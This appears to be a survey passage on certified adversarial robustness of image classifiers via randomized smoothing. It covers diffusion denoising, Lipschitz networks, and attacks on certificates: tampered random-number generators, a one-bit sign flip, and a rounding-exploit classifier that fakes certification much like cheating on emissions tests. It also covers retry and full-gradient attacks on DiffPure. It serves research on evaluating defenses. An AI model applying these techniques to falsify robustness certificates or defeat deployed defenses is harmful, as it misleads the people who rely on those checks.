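The standard procedure first runs f on typically 100 noisy copies and records the most common label. It then runs f on typically 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often that label appears. Using new copies keeps the choice of label from biasing the count.

The system uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p. With a failure probability of α = 0.001, it rules out every value of p that would give a count at least this high no more than a 0.1% chance, and takes the smallest remaining value as the bound. If the bound is above one half, the system returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

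Suppose the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "panda". The lower bound on p is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.145, rather than the 1.163 that p = 0.99 would give. With 99 of 100 copies, the share is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.91 and the radius to 0.67.

The sample size also puts a ceiling on the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a true share of that size would produce a unanimous vote with probability α. This gives a largest possible radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)):

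| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A network that answered "panda" on every image could never be fooled, but it would still get a radius of only 1.91 from 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5.

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately, so certifying 50,000 images at α = 0.001 could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Reducing α takes little extra work, however. With a unanimous vote, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many copies for the same radius. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

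Answering without a certificate takes much less computation. For this, Cohen and colleagues take a vote over fewer copies and abstain if the two leading labels are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time. The system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions by making a change slightly smaller than R, which may bring the vote so close to a tie that the system often abstains. The certificate rules out g returning a different answer, but a service that must always answer needs a larger margin.

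### Reducing the cost

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test set would take more than 1,500 hours, a figure *RRISE* (2026) also gives. Most studies therefore certify only a few hundred images.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten copies may be enough to see that an image can't be certified at the desired radius, which makes the other 99,990 unnecessary. The usual method can't stop early or continue past the planned number, because the chosen failure probability covers only one test.

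His solution is to divide the failure probability α among many tests. The system checks the count after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and allots a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of α to the check after 2^k copies. The fractions ½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total chance of failure stays at or below α however long the sampling lasts. Easy decisions take few copies, and the system can keep sampling for the hard ones.

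Voráček also improves the confidence bound by making it random. With n unanimous votes, the usual bound is α^(1/n). He draws a number w uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses (α/w)^(1/n), which is always higher. The usual bound is too cautious for most values of p because it fails with probability less than α. The random draw raises that probability to exactly α.

Newer methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. *RRISE* aims to certify a new image without many runs of the classifier by using a separate model to estimate the image's radius.

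### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies at that radius or more. Unlike robust accuracy under a particular attack, it is a lower bound, apart from the small failure probability and the usual uncertainty of a test sample. A later attack can't reduce it. Cohen and colleagues obtained these figures on 500 ImageNet images, using the best of several noise levels for each radius:

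| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The earlier method of Lecuyer and colleagues had certified 16% at radius 0.5. By 2021, better training had raised the best figure to 57%.

The next large gain came from removing the noise before classification. Salman and colleagues had proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020. The system adds noise to the image, a denoiser removes it, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. But their denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy was only 33% at radius 0.5.

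Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn by predicting a clean picture from a noisy one, so they already do what smoothing requires. The one technical step is to match the noise levels. At each stage of its process, a diffusion model expects √α times the image plus √(1 − α) times standard noise, where α here describes the stage and has nothing to do with the failure probability. The defender picks the stage at which

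σ² = (1 − α)/α

and multiplies the noisy image by √α before passing it to the model. With a public diffusion model and a public classifier, neither of them retrained, this certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1. Accuracy without an attack was 82.8% in the first case. At radius 3, however, it certified only 13.1%, and several older methods did better.

A diffusion model usually generates an image by removing noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better here. The model's first guess already uses all the information in the noisy image, and each further step adds a little new noise and may introduce false details. A single step also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters when the system must process 10,000 copies of each image.

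*DensePure* (2022) uses the same diffusion model and classifier, but denoises each copy several times, with several steps each time, and takes a vote among the results. In tests on 250 ImageNet images, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that the additional steps lower accuracy on clean images because they add variance. Taking five of these inner votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further. This can happen because voting makes easy images easier to certify but causes more errors on hard ones. With two classes, if one denoised version is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but if one version is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

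Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at the denoiser's mistakes. If the true noise is ε and the model's estimate is ε̂, the cleaned image equals

x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The denoising error grows with σ, so the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from. One remedy was to search for noise that maximized the classifier's error after denoising, using a step like those in projected gradient descent, and to train the classifier on the results. After this training, smoothing certified 74% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.

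They tested only 100 images, so the true figure at radius 0.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 82%, a range that includes the 71.1% reported by Carlini and colleagues. The comparison within the study is more informative. At radius 0.5, the same system certified 62% without any special training and 68% with training on random noise. The figure at radius 1.5 also rose, from 49% to 56%. It is reasonable to conclude that the training helps, but not that the record has risen by three points.

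### Choosing the noise level for each image

More noise permits a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture, so the noise level has to suit the radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested the diffusion method on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. With σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of images correctly and certified 35.3% at radius 0.75. It certified none at radius 1, because the maximum radius with 10,000 noisy copies is 3.20σ, or 0.80. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3% at radius 1, but accuracy without an attack fell to 48.0%.

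The best noise level also differs from image to image, so one might let the system choose it. But an attacker could then alter the image so that the system picks a different noise level, which would invalidate the certificate. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate still holds if the noise level stays constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee this, they treat the choice of noise level as a classification problem and smooth it too. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level σ and certifies that choice, and another labels the image using that σ. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add. They formalized all the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

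On ImageNet, the adaptive system certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, more than an earlier method for adapting the noise. But a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better at every radius listed up to 1.5, with 64.4% at radius 0.5. At radius 2, the adaptive system certified 17.0% and the fixed setting certified nothing. Adapting the noise is therefore useful mainly when one system has to cover both small and large changes.

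### What the distance leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within the stated distance. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but usually changes it by far more than 0.5 in straight-line distance, so the certificate doesn't apply. Researchers have developed similar certificates for some other kinds of change, including edits to text.

Many of the attacks on random transformations were instead limited by the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞). With a limit of 8/255, the attacker can change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image at once. The straight-line length of such a change can reach 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 24 times the radius of 0.5 at which the best systems certify around 70% of images. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by only a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certified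 figures are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies at 8/255 or 4/255.

Dividing the certified straight-line radius by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that noise with a different shape would work better for distances other than straight-line distance. Two papers from 2020 showed that other noise shapes can't do much better for ℓ∞.

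*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently, with standard deviation σ, for each of an image's d pixel values. Its proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors mostly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by a tiny amount s moves the total by s × d, so the attack succeeds once s reaches a modest multiple of σ/√d. With many pixels, the noise in the total is close to a bell curve whatever the shape of the individual noise, so choosing another shape doesn't avoid the problem. Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of the best result for a broad family of noise distributions.

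Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that for the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise variance in 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to d. This applies to any noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels. Dividing the straight-line radius by √d is therefore nearly optimal.

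With 100,000 copies, the certified radius can be at most 3.81σ, even if every copy gets the same label. Certifying a budget of 8/255 on an ImageNet image requires a radius of 12.2, so the defender needs a σ of at least 12.2/3.81, or about 3.2. That is more than three times the full range from black to white.

Higher resolution allows more noise. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-pixel one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can carry four times as much noise for the same visible content. The straight-line radius and √d both grow fourfold too, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make the ℓ∞ problem worse, but it doesn't solve it. A σ of 3.2 at 224 pixels corresponds to 0.8 at 56 pixels, which is still enough to hide most of a small picture.

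These impossibility results concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier. Blum and colleagues put "might" in their title, and a method that used specific facts about a network could in principle do better. But it would lose much of the appeal of smoothing, which works with any network because it doesn't rely on such facts.

### Certificates without randomness

Other certificates don't use randomness. One family limits how fast a network's output can change. Suppose a two-class network outputs a number y whose sign gives the class, and moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than Kr. Then no input change shorter than |y|/K can change the predicted class. K is called a Lipschitz constant.

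Finding a small K is difficult. A simple bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. Designers therefore build networks from layers that can't stretch distances at all, which gives K = 1.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network with up to two billion parameters. Its layers rotate the data with matrices that preserve length, and move information between neighboring pixels by shifting part of the data sideways. On ImageNet, it certified 22.4% of images at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind. A version trained for a smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, certified 41.2%.

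Smoothing does better on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at radius 1 in 2019 with a standard 50-layer network, and Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% in 2022, although their models were trained on additional data. Smoothing also does better on CIFAR-10, where both approaches have used extra data. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, while the diffusion method certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. A network that can never stretch distances is limited in what it can learn, and the version of LipNeXt trained for radius 1 classifies only 41.0% of ImageNet images correctly.

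Hu and colleagues raise two objections to smoothing. The first is that smoothing takes thousands of runs of the network, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one. This is a serious drawback for any service that has to certify each answer as it gives it. They also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more noisy copies. The second objection is weaker, because the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the chance of a false certificate, so a one-in-a-million failure rate is feasible.

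That calculation assumes that the random numbers are good. If someone has tampered with the generator, a smoothing certificate can be false far more often than α allows. A Lipschitz certificate avoids this risk because it uses no random numbers.

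## A tampered random number generator behind a certificate

A smoothing certificate is valid only if the noise is Gaussian, and defenders rarely check that it is. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, asked what an attacker could do by tampering with the noise without touching the network or the image. In their example, an analyst uses smoothing to confirm that a satellite image shows an enemy tank. Inflating the certified radius makes a doubtful identification look reliable. Shrinking it can make the analyst waste computing time on more noisy copies, or make the system abstain.

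### From a seed to Gaussian noise

A computer makes Gaussian noise in stages. First, a pseudo-random number generator turns a seed into a stream of whole numbers. The generator in this attack was PCG64, the default in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for the Python language. PCG64 updates a 128-bit number with the rule

Xₙ₊₁ = (a·Xₙ + c) mod m

and scrambles the bits of each result to produce a 64-bit output. In a toy version with a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the sequence begins 6, 1, 8, 11, 10.

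Dividing each output by the largest possible value gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program then has to convert them into numbers that follow a bell curve. It could apply the function Φ⁻¹ from the certificate formula, but NumPy uses a faster method that covers the bell curve with 256 pieces of equal area. Eight of the 64 bits determine the piece, one determines the sign, and the other 55 determine the position within the piece.

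The certificate's proof assumes Gaussian noise when it converts the winning label's vote share p into a distance, σΦ⁻¹(p). If the noise isn't Gaussian, the system still counts votes and applies the formula, but the votes come from a different cloud of images. For example, if every noise value is positive and σ = 0.25, the noise brightens each pixel value by 0.2 on average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the center of the cloud moves by about 11. The largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at this σ is 0.80, so the cloud is centered far outside the region that the certificate covers.

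### Swapping the distribution

Dahiya and colleagues tested their attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using the 110-layer network of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. Their first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution.

The errors went in both directions. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, left the radius the same or smaller on 80% of the images that kept their label. Gaussian noise with its negative values made positive inflated the radius by more than half on 28% of such images. Inflation of that size matters because Cohen and colleagues had found adversarial examples for 17% of ImageNet images within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice the radius.

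A defender could notice some of these swaps from a drop in the classifier's accuracy. With untampered noise, the system labeled 374 of the 500 images correctly. Uniform noise reduced this to 140, but the all-positive noise reduced it only to 314.

### Changing one bit in 64

The second attack was harder to see because it altered the generator itself. In its most effective form, it changed only the bit that sets the sign, turning some negative noise values positive. The attacker could choose how many to turn:

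| Negative values made positive | Radius inflated by more than half | Largest inflation | Streams passing NIST's frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28% of images | 81 times | 0 of 1,000 |
| One in two | 22% | 36 times | 0 of 1,000 |
| One in three | 14% | 27 times | 3 of 1,000 |
| One in five | 9% | 18 times | 299 of 1,000 |

The factor of 81 comes from a single image. Since no radius in this test could exceed 0.80, that image's true radius must have been below 0.01, so it had almost no certified robustness. A large factor is easy to reach when the true radius is small. For example, raising the estimated vote share from 50.5% to 84.5% multiplies the radius by 81. The share of images whose radius grew by more than half is a better measure of the damage. Even in the strongest version, the radius stayed the same or shrank on 24% of images.

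The last column refers to a suite of 15 statistical tests that Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Dahiya and colleagues say their attack passes these tests, but whether it does depends on how much data the defender tests. One of them, the frequency test, counts ones and zeros. A stream of a million bits contains 15,625 sign bits, and the mildest attack changes about 1,560 of them. The number of ones in an untampered stream typically varies by about 500, so the change usually shows. In 100,000 bits, the attack changes about 156 bits and chance variation is about 158, so the attack is hard to see. NIST's recommended minimum for this test is only 100 bits, which contain one or two sign bits. At a million bits, every version of the attack failed the suite, because NIST expects at least 980 of 1,000 streams to pass each test.

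Testing the finished noise works much better. If one in five negative values is turned positive, about 600 of every 1,000 noise values are positive, more than six standard deviations above the expected 500. A standard test for bell-shaped data, run on 5,000 values, detected every version of this sign attack. Another attack pulled some values towards zero and inflated radii by up to six times, and the test missed its mildest version.

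No set of tests can rule out tampering altogether. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a method that computes random functions of the input and trains a simple classifier on the results. By tampering only with the choice of those functions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model.

### The right distribution and unpredictability

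A generator can fail because its numbers have the wrong distribution or because an adversary can predict them. A certificate needs the right distribution, but a defender can draw 100,000 noise patterns once and use them for a whole set of images, as Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Each certificate keeps its stated failure probability, although errors on different images are no longer independent. The images must be chosen without knowledge of the noise, because an attacker who knew it could search for an image on which those patterns are misleading.

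A hidden choice must be unpredictable. In matching pennies, fair coin tosses don't help against an opponent who knows them in advance, but a slight bias costs little. If Odd shows heads 51% of the time, he loses an average of 0.02 pennies a round.

PCG64's output is well distributed, but that isn't enough to keep it secret. A generator is cryptographically secure if no feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues call PCG64 cryptographically secure, but *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) says that none of NumPy's generators meets that standard. Passing NIST's tests does not establish that a generator meets it.

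Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that its output reveals little about any one person's data. The noise must have the right distribution for the privacy guarantee to hold, and it must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can reproduce the noise can subtract it. Prabhu and colleagues found one library that takes its seed from the system clock. If the clock counts microseconds and an attacker knows the ten-second window in which the server started, there are only ten million seeds to try.

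### Dual EC

Dual EC is the best-known random number generator whose output can be predicted. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace its history in *Dual EC*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the design, and NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number.

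In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s, outputs sQ, and uses sP to make its next secret. Finding s from sQ would take an impractical amount of computation. But suppose the designer chose the points so that P = dQ and kept the number d. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so anyone who knows d can turn one output into the next secret and compute everything that follows. The actual generator drops some bits from each output, but few enough to guess.

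Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced this possibility in August 2007. NIST kept the standard and replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its software libraries. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015.

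Dual EC's output was also slightly biased, as researchers had shown before NIST adopted it. A statistical test can detect bias but not whether someone holds d. The back door would hardly matter for smoothing, because noise made with Dual EC would have close to the correct distribution, though it would be very slow to produce.

### When rounding breaks the proof

A certificate can also fail when nobody has tampered with the generator, because computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Voráček and Hein showed this with a classifier that looks at one pixel value x and checks whether (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255. The two are always equal in exact arithmetic, but on a computer rounding can make them differ, depending on the last digits of x. Noisy copies of a pixel with value a pass the check almost every time, while noisy copies of a black pixel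 pass only 46% of the time, so the smoothed classifier gives the two pixels different labels. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of at least 1.26 around a, even though the black pixel is only 0.82 away.

The proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, but after rounding they may barely overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found that some neighbor, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, shares almost none of its possible noisy copies. A given copy of the first image had about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the second. A classifier that uses the last digits can tell the two images apart, so its votes on one need not constrain its votes on the other.

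They used this to design a classifier that certified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3, even though each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could submit such a classifier to a regulator, much as carmakers built diesel engines that recognized emissions tests. They found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and correct ones on ordinary networks, so the main danger is a designer who wants to cheat.

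Their repair relies on image files storing whole numbers from 0 to 255. The system draws whole-number noise directly, using probabilities computed to very high precision, instead of adding Gaussian noise and rounding. The classifier therefore never sees leftover digits. The repair adds almost no time if the defender reuses the noise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, compared with 31.70 seconds when the system drew new noise for each image. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius fell to 0.6, which is correct. However, the repair assumes a source of fair coin tosses, which an attacker who tampers with the generator can take away.

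Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors in ordinary models. They searched just inside the certified radius for images that changed the label. Against randomized smoothing, they succeeded on up to 21% of handwritten digits, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%. Many such violations are tiny, and one involved an error in the 13th decimal place of the radius. But subtracting a small safety margin does not reliably prevent them, because rounding errors can grow with the number of operations. The paper recommends computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and certifying only the lower bound of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate against random linear classifiers to zero.

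Rounding errors can also undermine certificates that don't use random noise. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines this problem for Lipschitz certificates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a network's output can change with the order of additions, and that this order depends on the hardware and software running the network. An attacker can therefore design a network that behaves differently once deployed, and checking it in exact arithmetic will not reveal this.

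### Testing the noise in practice

Dahiya and colleagues recommend new standards for randomness in machine learning that include tests of the distribution each application uses. For Gaussian noise, they suggest running several tests on about 100,000 values. They also want designers to treat the code that shapes the noise as security-critical. Continuous testing would be slow, since the NIST suite alone takes hours to run. A defender who reuses one stored set of noise needs to test it only once.

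Prabhu and colleagues measured how much a protective tool called RNGGuard slows training. Enforcing safe seeds and generators raised the time for one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds. Testing all the random numbers as well raised it to 132 seconds. In a separate test of private training, checking only every tenth sequence, in parallel with the training, still raised the time from 55 to 108 seconds.

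Standards have changed little. NIST (2022) decided to revise its test suite and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators, but the 2010 edition is still current. The decision came before the attack on smoothing, and its stated aims do not include tests for Gaussian noise. PQShield (2022), a cryptography company, calls the suite obsolete and objects that people still present its results as the only evidence that a generator is suitable for cryptography. Rukhin and colleagues themselves had warned that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use.

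Among the main software libraries, Prabhu and colleagues found none that runs its generators through a full set of statistical tests. Most check only basic properties, such as whether the same seed reproduces the same numbers, a check that a tampered generator can pass every time. A few test some of the distributions they produce. For example, JAX Privacy, a differential privacy library, tests its Gaussian noise.

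## Fresh noise or fixed noise: three defenses with their randomness removed

If a defender reuses one stored set of noise, the defense is no longer random, because the same image always gets the same answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether this weakens a defense. They took three randomized defenses, reset the seed before every prediction so that the noise never changed, and attacked both the random and fixed versions. They concluded that none of the three owed its robustness to randomness, and that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. Their argument about repeated attempts has held up well, but their conclusion about DiffPure, one of the three defenses, has not.

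### Submitting the same image again

Suppose a randomized classifier uses fresh randomness for each query and labels an altered image correctly with probability p. If an attacker submits that image N times, the classifier labels it correctly every time with probability p^N. With p = 0.99 and 100 submissions, that probability is only 37%. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label returned for each query, not gradients.

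With fixed noise, the answer is the same on all 100 submissions. The defender drew that noise at random once, so there is a 99% chance that the answer is always right and a 1% chance that it is always wrong. Fixed and fresh noise are equally accurate on the first try, but the chance of at least one wrong answer grows with each resubmission only if the noise is fresh. With fixed noise, the attacker can still submit a slightly different image, which may get a different answer.

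Voting over noisy copies reduces the problem, but each vote needs many copies. If the base classifier is right on 60% of copies, 100 votes of 101 copies each will all be correct only about one time in eight. A vote of 1,001 copies is wrong less than once in a billion times, so retrying works only on images whose votes are nearly tied. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the results into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, randomized smoothing lost accuracy as the number of tries grew.

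The formula applies to each image separately, and p differs between images. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran DiffPure ten times on each image. On unaltered images, 91.0% of tries were correct, and 76.6% of images were labeled correctly on all ten. If p had been 0.91 for every image, only 39% would have been labeled correctly on all ten. So most images are almost always labeled correctly, and a minority are unreliable. When Wang and colleagues attacked the images with a budget of 4/255, 66.6% of tries were correct, and 35.2% of images were labeled correctly on all ten.

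The ten-try figure is the relevant one if an attacker can retry easily, isn't punished for failures and needs only one success. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that a login system may block someone after about ten attempts, whereas people sending spam or phishing messages can resubmit as often as they like.

### Attacking both versions

Lucas and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to each defense, including the noise in the fixed version.

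For randomized smoothing, the fresh-noise and fixed-noise versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. Attacking the average of several fixed copies is much like attacking the average over all possible noise. In theory, the fixed version should be easier to attack because the attacker can tailor an image to the known noise. For the same reason, the smoothing certificate no longer holds for the fixed version. Lucas and colleagues were surprised that knowing the noise made so little difference in practice.

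The second defense uses an energy-based model, which assigns each image an energy U, a number that is low for images like those it was trained on. The defense purifies an image by adding noise and then moving it step by step toward more typical images, which is meant to remove the attacker's pattern before classification. The fresh and fixed versions were almost equally robust. This is weak evidence, because the defense was so weak at a budget of 8/255 that the two versions could hardly have differed by much. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, had measured its accuracy at that budget as 12.6%, under an attack that ignored the purification step.

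DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three patterns, it matched the fresh-noise version. Lucas and colleagues stress that DiffPure retained 76% of its robustness with a single fixed pattern, and they credit most of that robustness to the denoising.

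But the error rate rose from 12% to 33%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that randomness contributes nothing. The 88% figure is also suspicious, because DiffPure gets only about 89% of untouched CIFAR-10 images right, which means the attack on the fresh version had hardly any effect. The jump to 83% with just two patterns suggests that changing the noise disrupted the attacker's search, since someone who knows both patterns should be able to look for an image that fools either one.

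The fixed version of DiffPure may still have been partly random. Lucas and colleagues treated the initial noise as its only random part, but the standard diffusion process also adds a little noise at each denoising step. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested attackers who knew some or all of this noise. Attackers who knew all of it removed most of the robustness, but much of the robustness remained when they knew only the initial noise.

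Lucas and colleagues also argue that fixed noise makes a defense easier to test. If the same input always gets the same answer, an evaluator can run a grid search, which checks a small slice of the space around an image point by point, without gradients. They tried this on the network that passes on only its strongest signals, a design that makes gradients misleading. Projected gradient descent (PGD) from a single starting point found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid search found 95%. On an undefended network the figures were 92% and 98%. A large gap between the two methods is a sign that the defense is making gradient attacks miss its weaknesses.

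### What fresh noise can add

Against fresh noise, the attacker has to choose an alteration δ before the draw. Against known noise, the attacker can choose a different δ for each draw. This gives an inequality:

max over δ of P( δ fools the model ) ≤ P( some δ fools the model )

In a single try, the best attacker is at least as likely to succeed against noise it knows as against fresh noise. Fixing the noise therefore can't help the defender against a perfect attacker who tries once. Suppose there are two equally likely noise patterns, and each can be beaten by an alteration that fails against the other. An attacker who knows the pattern always wins, while one who doesn't has a 50% chance in one try and a 99.9% chance of winning at least once in ten tries if the noise is redrawn each time.

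Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion purification resembles this example. The output depended about 170 times more on the noise than on small changes to the input. When they fixed all the noise and revealed it to the attacker, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. Alterations made for one noise pattern rarely worked on another, where accuracy was 77.4%.

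They also examined the denoising by itself and found that it moved an altered image farther from the original, increasing the straight-line distance between them from about 1.1 to 3.6. The denoising helps by compressing the differences between similar images. With the noise fixed, a cloud of slightly different images with a radius of 1.0 shrank to a radius of 0.24, so the attacker's change reached the classifier at about a quarter of its size.

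Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, meaning that randomness hides good attacks without removing them. This underestimates the protection randomness gives, because in normal use the attacker doesn't know the draw and can't rely on an alteration that works only for one draw. The term "masking" fits only the part of the robustness that a better search could overcome without knowing the noise.

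### Better attacks on DiffPure

That part turned out to be large. Attacking DiffPure requires the gradient of the classifier's error through every denoising step. Standard software stores every step's intermediate results, which takes more memory than a graphics card has, so Nie and colleagues used approximate gradients and reported a robust accuracy of 70.6%. Later researchers found better ways to compute the gradient and averaged it over many draws, as expectation over transformation (EOT) requires. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) both reduced the figure to about 46%.

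Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image and the noise at each step, then work backward, recomputing one step at a time. This gives the exact gradient with constant memory but takes about twice as long. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The tests used somewhat different models and images.

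| Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | Better gradients, averaged over draws | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | Better gradients, averaged over draws | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients, 20 draws per step | 42.8% |
| Liu and Wei | Attacker knows all the noise | 23.7% |

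About 28 points of the original figure therefore reflected poor attacks. Robust accuracy is another 19 points lower when the attacker knows the noise than under the best attack on fresh noise, which gives a rough estimate of how much unpredictability still helps against a single try. A better attack may reduce this benefit further, and retrying can remove it. Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in earlier gradient code, averaged over as many as 128 draws, and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. Robust accuracy then fell below 17.2%.

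Averaging can also work badly when draws have different weaknesses, because the average gradient may point toward an image that fools few of them. Wang and colleagues instead look for the largest group of draws that one alteration can fool, and give those draws more weight. Across three purification defenses, they found that between 33% and 46% of attacked images fooled some draws but not others.

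The energy-based approach fared worse than DiffPure. Hill and colleagues had built a much stronger version than the one Lucas and colleagues tested. It applies this update 1,500 times:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

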